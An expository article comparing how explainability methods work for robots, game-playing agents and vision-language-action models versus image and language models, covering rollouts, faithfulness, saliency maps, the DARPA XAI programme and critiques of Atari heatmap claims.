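# Explaining the decisions of robots and other acting systems, compared with language and vision models

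## What there is to explain when a machine acts

Explainability research tries to explain the outputs of trained neural networks in terms a person can follow. Its best-known methods deal with networks that label images or continue text. Robots, game-playing programs and driving systems also use trained networks, but those networks output actions, and an action changes the scene from which the next input comes. An explanation therefore has to cover more than a single input and its output.

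*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) describes a user who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may well ask what the robot is doing, how a warm drink will become cold, and why the robot didn't go to the refrigerator. The last question has two good answers, a cause (the user's younger brother drank the cold one this morning) and a purpose (the user will want a cold drink when going out later). Sakai and Nagai label these "how come?" and "what for?". With a robot, the user's first question is often what it is doing. They point out that users don't need to ask this about an image classifier, because they know its task from the start.

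### Policies, rollouts and the closed loop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of water across a table to a tray, and a kettle stands in the way. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next: the positions and speeds of the cup, the kettle and the arm's joints, and how full the cup is. The arm's controller seldom has all of this information, so it works from an *observation*, here one or two camera images and the joint readings. An *action* is one movement command, covering a fraction of a second. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that turns observations into the next action.

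Researchers write the whole arrangement as a Markov decision process. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, use this version for robot learning:

M = (S, A, T, R, H, μ₀)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. H is the time limit in steps. The *reward* R is a number that scores an action taken in a state. For the cup, it might be 1 once the cup stands on the tray and 0 before that. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. A *rollout* is one complete run, ending in success, failure or at the time limit, and the *success rate* is the share of rollouts that complete the task.

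Developers train many robot policies by imitation, without any reward. People steer the arm through the task, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. This changes the possible explanations for why a robot acted as it did. Any action by an agent trained on reward can be explained by saying that it should maximise total reward, and Sakai and Nagai object that making a policy transparent yields little beyond that. The nearest equivalent for a policy trained by imitation is that a person once did something similar in a similar-looking scene.

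The arm works in a *closed loop*: each action changes the observations on which later actions depend. But current robot policies commonly output a "chunk" of several actions and carry out part of it before taking in a new image. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put the longest of these periods without a new image at half a second to a second, so a movement may respond to a scene that has since changed. They also note that widely used policies often receive only the latest one or two camera frames, while the human demonstrators drew on memory and on information that no camera recorded. Part of the reason for a movement can therefore lie in the demonstrations and be missing from the current image.

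### Three questions about one cup

A robot arm carrying a cup across a table slows halfway and swings left, passing a kettle on that side. An onlooker could ask why the arm made this movement at that moment, why it took this route, or what would have happened on the other route.

"Why this movement now?" is about one observation and one action, and a good answer might point to the edge of the kettle in the camera image. "Why this route?" is about a run of perhaps a hundred actions, and no single action contains the route. The kettle may explain every small swerve, while which side the arm passes on depends on something else, such as where the tray stood or which way the demonstrators tended to go. "What would have happened on the other route?" is about events that never took place, so they are not in the recording of the rollout. Answering it requires running the arm again, simulating it,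 or relying on a learned model of how the scene behaves.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts the literature by what each method explains: a single action, a particular sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. The movement corresponds to a single action, and the route to a sequence. An account of the whole policy would cover general tendencies, such as whether this arm usually passes obstacles on the left. The question about the other route can arise at any of these levels.

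"Why this label?", asked of an image classifier, resembles the question about the movement. There is one input and one output from a fixed list of names, and the picture stays the same whatever the network outputs. "Why this word?" is closer to the robot's situation than it may seem, since a language model adds each word to its own input and an early choice shapes the later ones. But a researcher can rewind a text to any word, change it and continue, for the price of some computing time. Half a cup of water on the table does not rewind. (A language model that runs code or sends emails is an acting system too, and some of this convenience goes.)

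### Delay, feedback and outputs without names

The arm's grip in the first second may determine whether the cup slips in the ninth. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often estimate such later effects with a *value function*, which predicts the total reward still to come. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) points out that this total doesn't show when each consequence occurs. A low value might reflect a spill in the next half-second or a missed tray much later.

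A robot arm's outputs are harder to put into words than a classifier's, such as "zebra". They are a handful of decimal numbers that shift and turn the arm's hand by small amounts, and no language has a word for most combinations of them. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, give this as one reason why tools for looking inside language models do not carry over cleanly to robots. Their other reason is that researchers have to run whole rollouts to check whether an internal change has the effect they expect. Hiding part of a photograph and classifying it again is quick and safe, whereas a failed trial with a real arm can damage the objects it handles.

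Continuous outputs also make small errors more dangerous. When a system imitates discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, its errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator of continuous movements can grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Producing actions in chunks, or using policies that generate movements from random noise, can reduce this effect.

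One popular way to explain an opaque policy is to train a readable stand-in model, such as a short list of rules, to copy its choices. A stand-in that picks the same action as the policy on 99% of steps is very good for a single decision, but a robot that takes 50 commands a second goes through 200 steps in four seconds. If the errors are independent, the chance that the two match on all 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% per step the chance is 82%, and to reach 90% the stand-in would have to match on about 99.95% of steps.

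Treating errors as independent is a simplification, and the real result can be better or worse. Errors may bunch at a few hard moments, which leaves more rollouts free of them, and a mismatch of a millimetre may not matter. But if the stand-in controls the arm, one wrong action can put the cup where the policy would never have put it, and the 99% figure, measured on the policy's own rollouts, no longer applies there. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. An imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With ε at 0.1% and T at 200, that is 40 mistakes, against an average of 0.2 if errors did not lead to further errors. With ε at 1%, the formula gives 400, twice the number of steps, so the bound is uninformative.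 The paper's remedy for training, called DAgger, lets the imitator act and then collects the teacher's choices in the situations it reaches. A stand-in model used for explanation can be checked in the same way, by letting it act and comparing its choices with the policy's.

### How a vision-language-action model is built

Several of the cases below concern a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the boom in such models to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. RT-2 was a language model that could process images, and Google had trained it to output robot actions directly. Developers still usually follow much the same method, taking a model that has already learned from web images and text and training it further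 on robot demonstrations.

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly available model. An image encoder turns patches of the camera picture into lists of numbers, and a small projector converts these into the format in which a language model receives words. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, processes them together with the instruction. It outputs seven *tokens*, one for each dimension of the movement. Tokens are the units in which language models read and write text. The developers divided the range of each dimension into 256 bins and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens to these bins, so a token that used to stand for a rare piece of text now stands for a small shift of the hand. They trained the model on 970,000 robot episodes, and it produces about six actions a second on a single high-end consumer graphics card. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents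 a later variant that outputs continuous numbers instead of action tokens.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps an image-and-text backbone but generates movements with a separate, smaller set of weights, the *action expert*. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a chunk of continuous actions, a technique called flow matching. The robots in the experiments have two arms, a wheeled base and a lift, so each action consists of 18 or 19 numbers, sent 50 times a second. Before the robot moves, the model writes a short subtask. Given "put away the dishes", it might write "pick up the plate". The action expert then works from the subtask instead of the original command. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from the training data. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the model, now sells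 access to newer models, as it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), but π0.5 remains open to download, so outside researchers can examine its internals.

The two designs pose different problems for explanation. OpenVLA produces movements through the same output layer as words, so a method that interprets a language model through its vocabulary needs only some adaptation, whereas π0.5 produces movements in a part of the network that doesn't produce words.

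Much of the testing takes place in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark that Liu and colleagues built. It has 130 tasks in four suites, and each task comes with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Three of the suites have ten tasks each and vary one thing at a time. In the Spatial suite, the arm must put a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls that differ only in position. The Object suite changes the thing to pick up, and the Goal suite keeps the scene fixed and changes what the arm should do in it. The fourth suite has 100 tasks that mix these variations. The simulator counts a rollout as a success when a logical condition holds, such as "the bowl is on the plate". A researcher can restart the same scene as often as necessary and alter one detail. However, the condition doesn't depend on the route, so a cup that went round the kettle on either side would score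 the same.

### Faithfulness and the main kinds of explanation

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a text classifier with heatmaps that highlight random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these heatmaps, since a silly-looking one warns of an error, yet the heatmaps reflect nothing of how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, and that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. With an acting system, an explanation can also be faithful to one step and still misrepresent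 the whole sequence of steps.

A *saliency map* is a heatmap of the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. It can be tested by hiding the highlighted region, which should change the result if that region matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) build this test into their method in *Embodied Interpretability*, masking regions of the camera image and estimating how strongly each one influences the predicted action. The share of influence that fell on irrelevant parts of the scene helped to predict how well a policy would cope with new conditions. Such a map addresses why a robot makes a particular movement at a given moment, but not why it takes a particular route.

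*Counterfactuals* state what would have happened had one thing been different. We can change the input (how far would the kettle have to move before the arm passed on the right?) or change the action and follow the consequences. Saulières notes that reinforcement learning research has made little use of counterfactuals that change the input. For robots, *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that studying a network's internals does not reveal when during a task the policy needs the camera or the instruction, or how losing either affects later states and actions. Finding this out requires changing the real inputs and letting the rollout continue.

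Other methods examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given quantity, such as the position of the cup, from these activations. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section explains, search the activations for meaningful features without a predefined list of quantities. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the policy uses it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines this gap in robot policies. *Steering* goes further by changing chosen activations while the model runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues raised activations linked to words like "fast" in OpenVLA, and the simulated arm made larger movements than when they raised those linked to "slow".

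Some models also put their reasons into words before or alongside the action. These *stated reasons* are the easiest explanations to read and among the hardest to verify, because a network can write a sensible sentence and move the arm for other reasons. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that current methods for aligning reasoning with action are insufficient, because the intermediate reasoning steps may contradict one another or describe things that are not in the scene. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to score whether the reasoning is coherent and fits the observation, and used the score as a reward in further training. On a synthetic test set of rare situations, the resulting policy was 1.6 times as responsive to the change in circumstances as a leading competitor. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because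 the critic scores outward signs of faithfulness, and a coherent, accurate sentence may still have played no part in moving the arm.

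## Why explanation research has centred on language and images

The term "explainable AI" comes from work on acting systems. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) credits it to a 2004 paper by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso about simulated soldiers in an army training system. The explanation was meant to let a user who had given an order follow the reasoning from that order to the soldiers' actions.

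Many early AI programs reasoned with explicit rules, so they could record each step. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe how these records became the basis for explanations. They add that the explanations fell short of what users needed, because summarizing a program's inner workings isn't enough to explain it. Neural networks keep no such record, and most methods since developed for them explain a classifier's output.

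### Two problems side by side

In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a four-year programme on explainable AI that covered both classifiers and agents. The data analytics part concerns a network that picks out events of interest in video, images and text, and an intelligence analyst who decides which of its recommendations to report and which to discard as false alarms. The autonomy part concerns an agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that carries out missions, and an operator who reviews its behaviour afterwards and decides which future tasks to give it. Gunning and Aha say the programme chose these two areas because both types of learning (from labelled examples and from reward) are important, and because the department is interested in both intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

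Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told prospective bidders that a team could choose either problem or both, and that DARPA expected to fund each team at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. The autonomy problem was restricted to simulated agents, such as a simulated drone, and to explanations of high-level decisions that mean something to the user, "not low level motor control". This is reasonable for an operator who assigns missions and has little use for explanations of rotor speeds, but it meant that the programme did not ask teams to explain movements like those of an arm carrying a cup.

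DARPA illustrated the aim of the whole programme with a picture of a cat. A current system would label it "cat" with a probability of 0.93, and a future one would add that it has fur, whiskers and claws. The diagram also lists user questions such as "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?", which suit a system that acts, such as a drone, better than one that labels images.

Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* lists the eleven teams that DARPA chose to build explainable systems. Five worked only on data analytics (SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Rutgers, Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Dallas) and three only on autonomy (Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon and the research company PARC). Berkeley, UCLA and Charles River Analytics, a research firm in Massachusetts, worked on both. Counting these three in both groups, the division was fairly even,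 with eight teams on analytics and six on autonomy.

The autonomy teams worked mostly in games and simulators. PARC used simulated drones, Oregon State built its own strategy game, and UCLA simulated robots doing everyday tasks in virtual reality and cars driving in a video-game engine. Carnegie Mellon worked with many systems, including mobile service robots.

### What the autonomy teams reported

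Charles River Analytics, working with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, applied one method to both problems, demonstrating it on a pedestrian detector and on an agent that played the Atari game *Amidar*. The team examined how a trained network represented concepts that people had defined in advance. It then systematically included or removed those concepts and used the results to build a causal model of how each one affected the network's output. Users received the explanation as a short narrative.

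In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) reported from their own experience that many reinforcement-learning agents that seem to perform well are "extremely brittle" and do not lend themselves to explanation. Causal models allowed rich explanations, but it was not always clear how to present these explanations, and they had to be closely tailored to the scenario. People also formed wildly wrong ideas of how the AI worked and often held on to them.

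The finding about brittleness matters most here because an explanation such as "The agent turned back because an enemy was near" implies that the agent would also turn back from a similar enemy a little further along. If a small change in the scene stops the agent from playing competently, the explanation describes only one moment and doesn't help the user predict what the agent will do. Classifiers can be brittle too, but their mistakes don't lead them into further unfamiliar situations. The finding is one team's judgement, and the other five autonomy teams may have had a different experience.

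DARPA's own account of the results leans towards classifiers. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, who managed the programme in its later years, presents four results:

- Berkeley used explanation algorithms to check whether an image classifier was looking at the right evidence, which raised its accuracy on bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%.
- Rutgers and GE Healthcare explained the detection of collapsed lungs in medical images by showing radiologists well-chosen examples.
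- Carnegie Mellon, which DARPA had listed under autonomy alone, built a tool for finding classifiers that an attacker has secretly tampered with.
- Berkeley found that a self-driving system that takes written advice from users was safer and earned more trust.

Only the driving result concerns a system that acts. A manager picks such examples to impress an audience, so they are a poor measure of where the effort went. Turek also draws general lessons from user studies with about 12,700 participants, including that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. These lessons do not distinguish analysts from operators.

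The programme could have shown whether agents are harder to explain than classifiers, but it produced no direct comparison because the teams each worked on their own test problems. Gunning had planned for them to tackle common problems in each area during the second phase, but DARPA later decided that it would learn more from a variety.

### Counting the papers

Nauta and colleagues provide the best count of the wider literature. They searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing words such as "explain" or "interpretable", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and work on other subjects left 361, of which 312 introduced a new method of explanation. They sorted these 312 by the type of data the explained model uses and the task it performs. A paper can fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

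| Type of data | Share of papers | Task of the model | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 41% | Classification | 63% |
| Text | 31% | Regression (predicting a number) | 10% |
| Tables | 22% | Recommendation | 9% |
| Time series | 13% | Question answering | 6% |
| Graphs | 10% | Representation learning | 6% |
| User and item ratings | 10% | Policy learning | 5% |
| Video | 2% | Generation | 5% |

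Five per cent of the 312 papers is about 16, compared with almost 200 on classification. Of all the papers, 64% explain single predictions. For a robot arm, this would mean explaining one movement, so most of the methods would not explain why the arm took a particular route, even if someone adapted them to robots.

The choice of conferences affects these figures. Two of the twelve cover computer vision and one covers language processing, and together these three supplied 80 of the 361 papers. That alone doesn't explain the imbalance, because even if we drop all 80 and assume that none dealt with policies, the policy share rises only to about 7%. A more serious problem is the lack of any conference on robotics, autonomous agents or human-robot interaction, where we would expect to find much of the work on explaining robots. The search words also miss papers that call a policy "transparent"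 or "understandable".

Saulières also used those words, and searched well beyond the leading conferences. His survey of explainable reinforcement learning covers more than 250 papers up to 2024. The field is hardly neglected, since he could start from twelve earlier surveys and follow their references. He also added any other paper he found on Google Scholar that proposed or used a relevant method, even if it was rarely cited.

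The total of 250 papers is generous, however. Saulières counts 54 papers in which the policy itself has a readable form, such as a set of rules, an equation or a decision tree, and another 34 in which a readable stand-in copies an opaque policy. Of the 54, 20 concern hierarchical policies, which split a task into subtasks. Twelve of these aimed at interpretability. The other eight aimed to improve performance, and Saulières includes them because their structure could also help to explain what an agent does. The total also can't be compared with the 16 papers in the earlier review, which covered fewer years and venues and counted only new methods.

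Part of this literature borrows from work on classifiers. Saulières describes studies that apply LIME and SHAP, which researchers originally used to explain classifiers. Both methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. One of the twelve earlier surveys sorts methods for agents by the categories used for classifiers. Researchers have not agreed on a scheme designed for agents, so Saulières proposes his own.

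Explanations of game-playing and simulated agents trained on reward are therefore fairly plentiful. There is much less work on general robot policies trained by imitation, and neither review covers it. Nauta and colleagues stopped at 2020, before Google announced RT-2, and Saulières includes only agents that learned by reinforcement. In 2026, Jin and colleagues cited six other studies of what vision-language-action models represent internally, some of them concurrent with their own, while they described the same kind of research on language models as mature. Their reference list may not be complete, but it gives a rough idea of the size of the newer field.

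### Names for outputs

Jin and colleagues trace part of the difference to words. Suppose a researcher has found a direction in a language model's activations, a pattern of numbers that the model seems to use as a unit, and wants to know what it stands for. The model's last step multiplies its activations by a matrix with one row for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which gives every entry a score. The researcher can apply the same matrix to the direction:

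scores = W · d

Here W is the output matrix and d is the direction. If "fork", "spoon" and "knife" get the highest scores, the direction probably has to do with cutlery. This technique is called the *logit lens*. A researcher can also collect the passages in which the direction is most active and look for what they have in common. Another language model can read the passages, suggest a description and test it on new ones, so researchers can study thousands of directions with little effort.

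A robot policy may not have an output matrix, and if it does, the matrix produces shifts and turns of the hand. We can know that a direction favours a movement of four millimetres to the left without knowing whether the arm is reaching for a cup, avoiding a kettle or setting something down. Jin and colleagues write that the output of such a model becomes meaningful only after many correct steps.

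This argument holds for robot arms, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) that started as a language model keeps some of its vocabulary. Its internal activations can therefore correspond to words even though its output contains none. For example, Häon and colleagues found activations linked to words like "fast".

The argument about readable outputs explains less well why there was so little work on policies before 2020. Many of the best-known agents of those years played video games, and their actions had short, clear names such as "left" and "fire". If readable outputs were the main requirement, researchers could have explained these agents about as easily as image classifiers. Naming an action "left" doesn't tell the user what the agent is trying to do, but this difficulty arises because the agent's purpose depends on a sequence of actions, and it would remain even if every action had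 a name.

### The price of a check

Researchers also have to test a proposed explanation, which takes little compute for classifiers. One common test hides the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, one after another, and runs the network once after each change. Nauta and colleagues list 31 papers that used this test or its reverse, which adds the parts one by one.

The same test works on a policy if the aim is to explain one action. But to find out whether a feature matters for the task, researchers have to run the policy to the end many times, because success varies from one rollout to the next. Suppose that switching off a feature lowers a robot's success rate from 90% to 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting this drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs about 200 rollouts with the feature on and 200 with it off. Testing 100 features against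 the same baseline takes 20,200 rollouts. At 30 seconds per rollout, a real arm would have to run continuously for a week, not counting the time someone spends putting the objects back.

Rollouts are easier to run in simulators, where a laboratory can run many copies of a scene at once, and simple video games run faster still. The difficulty of running rollouts is therefore a good reason for the shortage of work on physical robots, but a weaker one for the shortage of work on game-playing agents. It also affects how researchers design their studies. Jin and colleagues, for example, rank the features of a robot policy in advance so that they have to test only a small selection.

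Image and text datasets offer another easy check, because they often include human judgements about what matters. If people have outlined the bird in a photograph, a researcher can measure how much of a heatmap falls inside the outline. About 60 of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed compare explanations with an expected answer based on knowledge of the subject. Such comparisons measure plausibility, not faithfulness, but they produce a number to report. Nobody has a comparable list of the right reasons for a robot's actions, such as passing a kettle on the left.

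### Shared material, money and capable robots

A lack of common test problems seems a less convincing cause, because half of the teams in each area of the DARPA programme had a type of problem in common. Four of the eight analytics teams listed visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture, and three of the six autonomy teams listed the strategy game *StarCraft II*. A shared game still takes more work than a shared set of pictures, because someone must train an agent to play it well before there is anything to explain.

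Access to trained networks probably matters more. Jin and colleagues experimented on two open models, OpenVLA and π0.5, and Häon and colleagues also used OpenVLA. These studies appeared within about two years of OpenVLA's release in 2024. Researchers may have been waiting for models whose internals they could examine, or for robot policies worth explaining. The timing fits both explanations equally well, because open weights and wide-ranging abilities became available to outside researchers at about the same time.

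The DARPA programme offered the same terms for both problems. Eight teams worked on analytics and six on autonomy, a far more even split than the 63% and 5% in the conference papers. Capable groups came forward when a funder asked for work on agents, which suggests that money and encouragement were part of what the field lacked. However, DARPA also chose the teams and may have balanced them on purpose.

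Users may have drawn research towards classifiers instead. Two of the classifier results in Turek's selection involved an outside partner with a use for the method. GE Healthcare worked with Rutgers on the lung images, and Carnegie Mellon's tool served a programme on tampered classifiers at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Radiologists and security analysts already worked with classifiers, while few people outside a laboratory had a general-purpose robot whose behaviour they needed to understand. Two partnerships are weak evidence for a whole field, but the explanation is plausible.

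The late arrival of capable robot policies best explains the gap in robotics, but this explanation doesn't apply to games. Strong game-playing agents already existed in 2016, when Gunning's briefing opened with two examples of the new AI: IBM's question-answering system Watson, and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players that March. No robot could yet follow a written instruction in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a detailed account of a robot that does one thing in one laboratory would have interested few people.

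The difficulty that Druce and colleagues met persists despite better performance. Jin and colleagues cite studies suggesting that a robot policy can complete its tasks without an understanding that carries over to new ones, and they warn against assuming that its activations contain clean, general concepts. An arm that reliably puts the bowl on the plate may have learned something about bowls and plates, or only a path that happens to end at the plate. If it learned only the path, a method borrowed from language models, where researchers expect to find concepts, could wrongly explain its movements in terms of bowls and plates.

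## Heatmaps from image recognition applied to Atari players and robot arms

Saliency maps moved early from image classifiers to agents. An agent that plays a video game receives a picture at every step, so a researcher can make a heatmap for each frame and watch them as a film. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They worked at Oregon State University, which had one of the autonomy teams in the DARPA programme. Current work on robot arms still uses the method's basic steps.

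### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

The agents see a greyscale picture of 80 by 80 pixels and keep a memory of earlier frames. Their network has two outputs. The *actor* gives every possible action a score, and the *critic* estimates the reward still to come. To find out how much the actor depends on the area around the pixel (i, j), the method smudges that area:

Φ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

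Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out over several pixels. All the multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the result is the original frame with one soft smudge. The network then processes both versions, and the saliency of the spot is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ)‖²

where π stands for the list of action scores. Suppose the scores for "left", "stay" and "right" are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and become 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 when the smudge covers the ball. The saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If a smudge in an empty corner only moves the last score from 1.0 to 1.1, the saliency there is 0.005. Repeating this at every fifth pixel takes 256 runs of the network per frame, compared with 6,400 for every pixel. The critic's map works the same way, with the value estimate in place of the action scores.

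Earlier maps for agents mostly used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Gradients take little compute, but Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps poor because such changes often have no physical meaning. Covering part of the picture with a grey square adds new edges and colours, whereas blurring it mostly removes information. If the ball is blurred, for example, the agent can be less certain where it is.

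### What the films seemed to show

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. In the maps, the actor's output depended on little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and hardly on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited the game's predictability, and that it had overfit to this one opponent. From ordinary video, they had thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top.

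This may be right, but the map alone doesn't establish it. The method blurs only the current frame and leaves the agent's memory of earlier frames intact, so an agent that has followed the ball closely would also lose little when the ball is blurred. A few games against a different opponent would have tested overfitting more directly.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their heatmaps on a problem with a known answer. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely action. For control agents, these pixels had random values. All the agents played at or above human level and looked alike on video, but the heatmaps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. The researchers then showed 31 students a pair of Breakout agents and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent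 rose from 35.5% without heatmaps to 58.1% with them.

Heatmaps can reveal that an agent depends on something it shouldn't, at least when that thing is clearly visible. Saying that the agent is aiming, luring or planning is a much larger claim than saying what it depends on.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used such maps. From a pool of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour, all from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, and three came with further experimental evidence. Eight claims, including those about Pong, were from the Oregon State paper, and none of the eight was supported by an experiment. Some claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear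 what observation could disprove this.

Their main objection concerns what a smudge does. A game program keeps a *game state* (the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, and the score) and draws each picture from it. A saliency method alters the picture after the program has drawn it. The ball stays where it was, and the network receives an image that the game would never produce, so its response may reveal little about normal play. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

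- A *distortion* alters pixels but neither the game state nor anything a person would consider meaningful. Most saliency methods do this.
- A *semantics-preserving* change alters the state but keeps the concept under study. If we mirror the wall of bricks in Breakout, the tunnel through it is on the other side but is still a tunnel.
- A *fat-hand* change alters the state and, unintentionally, the concept as well, as when a researcher teleports the player to a new position to study one effect and disturbs several others.

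Semantics-preserving changes are the useful ones for testing an explanation. If an agent has learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should matter to the agent wherever it appears. The team tested three explanations on agents without memory, using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly.

Good Breakout agents often knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Saliency maps light up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency around the tunnel weakened in one direction and grew in the other. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern, so the bright spot depended heavily on where the tunnel was. The experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it undermines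 the evidence for aiming but doesn't rule it out.

In Amidar, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies, the maps often highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. The team changed the display in four ways: resetting the score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts and typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Over the first 1,000 steps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so saliency accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in reward.

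The heatmap correctly showed that the agent depended on the displayed score, but not what the agent used the score for or how badly it would play if the display showed a false score.

In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to light up more than distant ones, as if the agent were watching for danger. The team first measured the correlation between an enemy's distance and its salience over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved enemies closer and further away. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies are more salient. "Object maps" come from painting over a whole object with the background colour, and "blur maps" come from the Oregon State method.

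| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, given the p-value of 0.35 that the paper reports beside it.)

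Atrey and colleagues summarise this as an absence of correlation, but in the blur maps all five correlations are negative during ordinary play. A viewer who thought that nearer enemies lit up more was therefore seeing a real but weak pattern. When the team moved the enemies, the pattern remained only for enemy 1, and only faintly, so distance apparently caused little or none of it. The samples for the other four enemies were smaller, which could hide a weak effect.

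The paper concludes that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it by themselves. The experiments cover two games and one type of agent, and the team formed its hypotheses mostly by watching its own maps, so the results don't refute the 46 published claims. They do show that such claims can easily be wrong, and that researchers can check them when they control the game.

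### A heatmap followed by an experiment

The natural defence of saliency maps is that they are useful for exploration, provided someone then tests the resulting hypotheses by experiment. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this with an agent that plays CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end.

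Their maps start from a layer in the middle of the network instead of the screen. They used *integrated gradients*, which gradually raises the layer's activations from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on the value estimate at every step. They then grouped the results into a few features, several of which corresponded to objects such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activations. If the map is right about the buzzsaw feature, removing that feature should make the agent run into buzzsaws without changing the rest of its play.

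The team edited the weights of the next layer so that it ignored everything along v, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while failures caused by enemies stayed about the same. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies raised the failures they caused from 0.16% to 4.69%. This is much better evidence than a bright patch, because the maps led to a specific prediction about behaviour that came true.

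The maps didn't show everything, though. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed on 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them. Hilton and colleagues also found that the sign of an effect was sometimes odd, with the same buzzsaw having a positive effect in one spot and a negative effect in the next. When they trained an agent on only 100 fixed levels, the features became much harder to interpret and often focused on irrelevant background objects. They suspect that interpretable features need varied training, but call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

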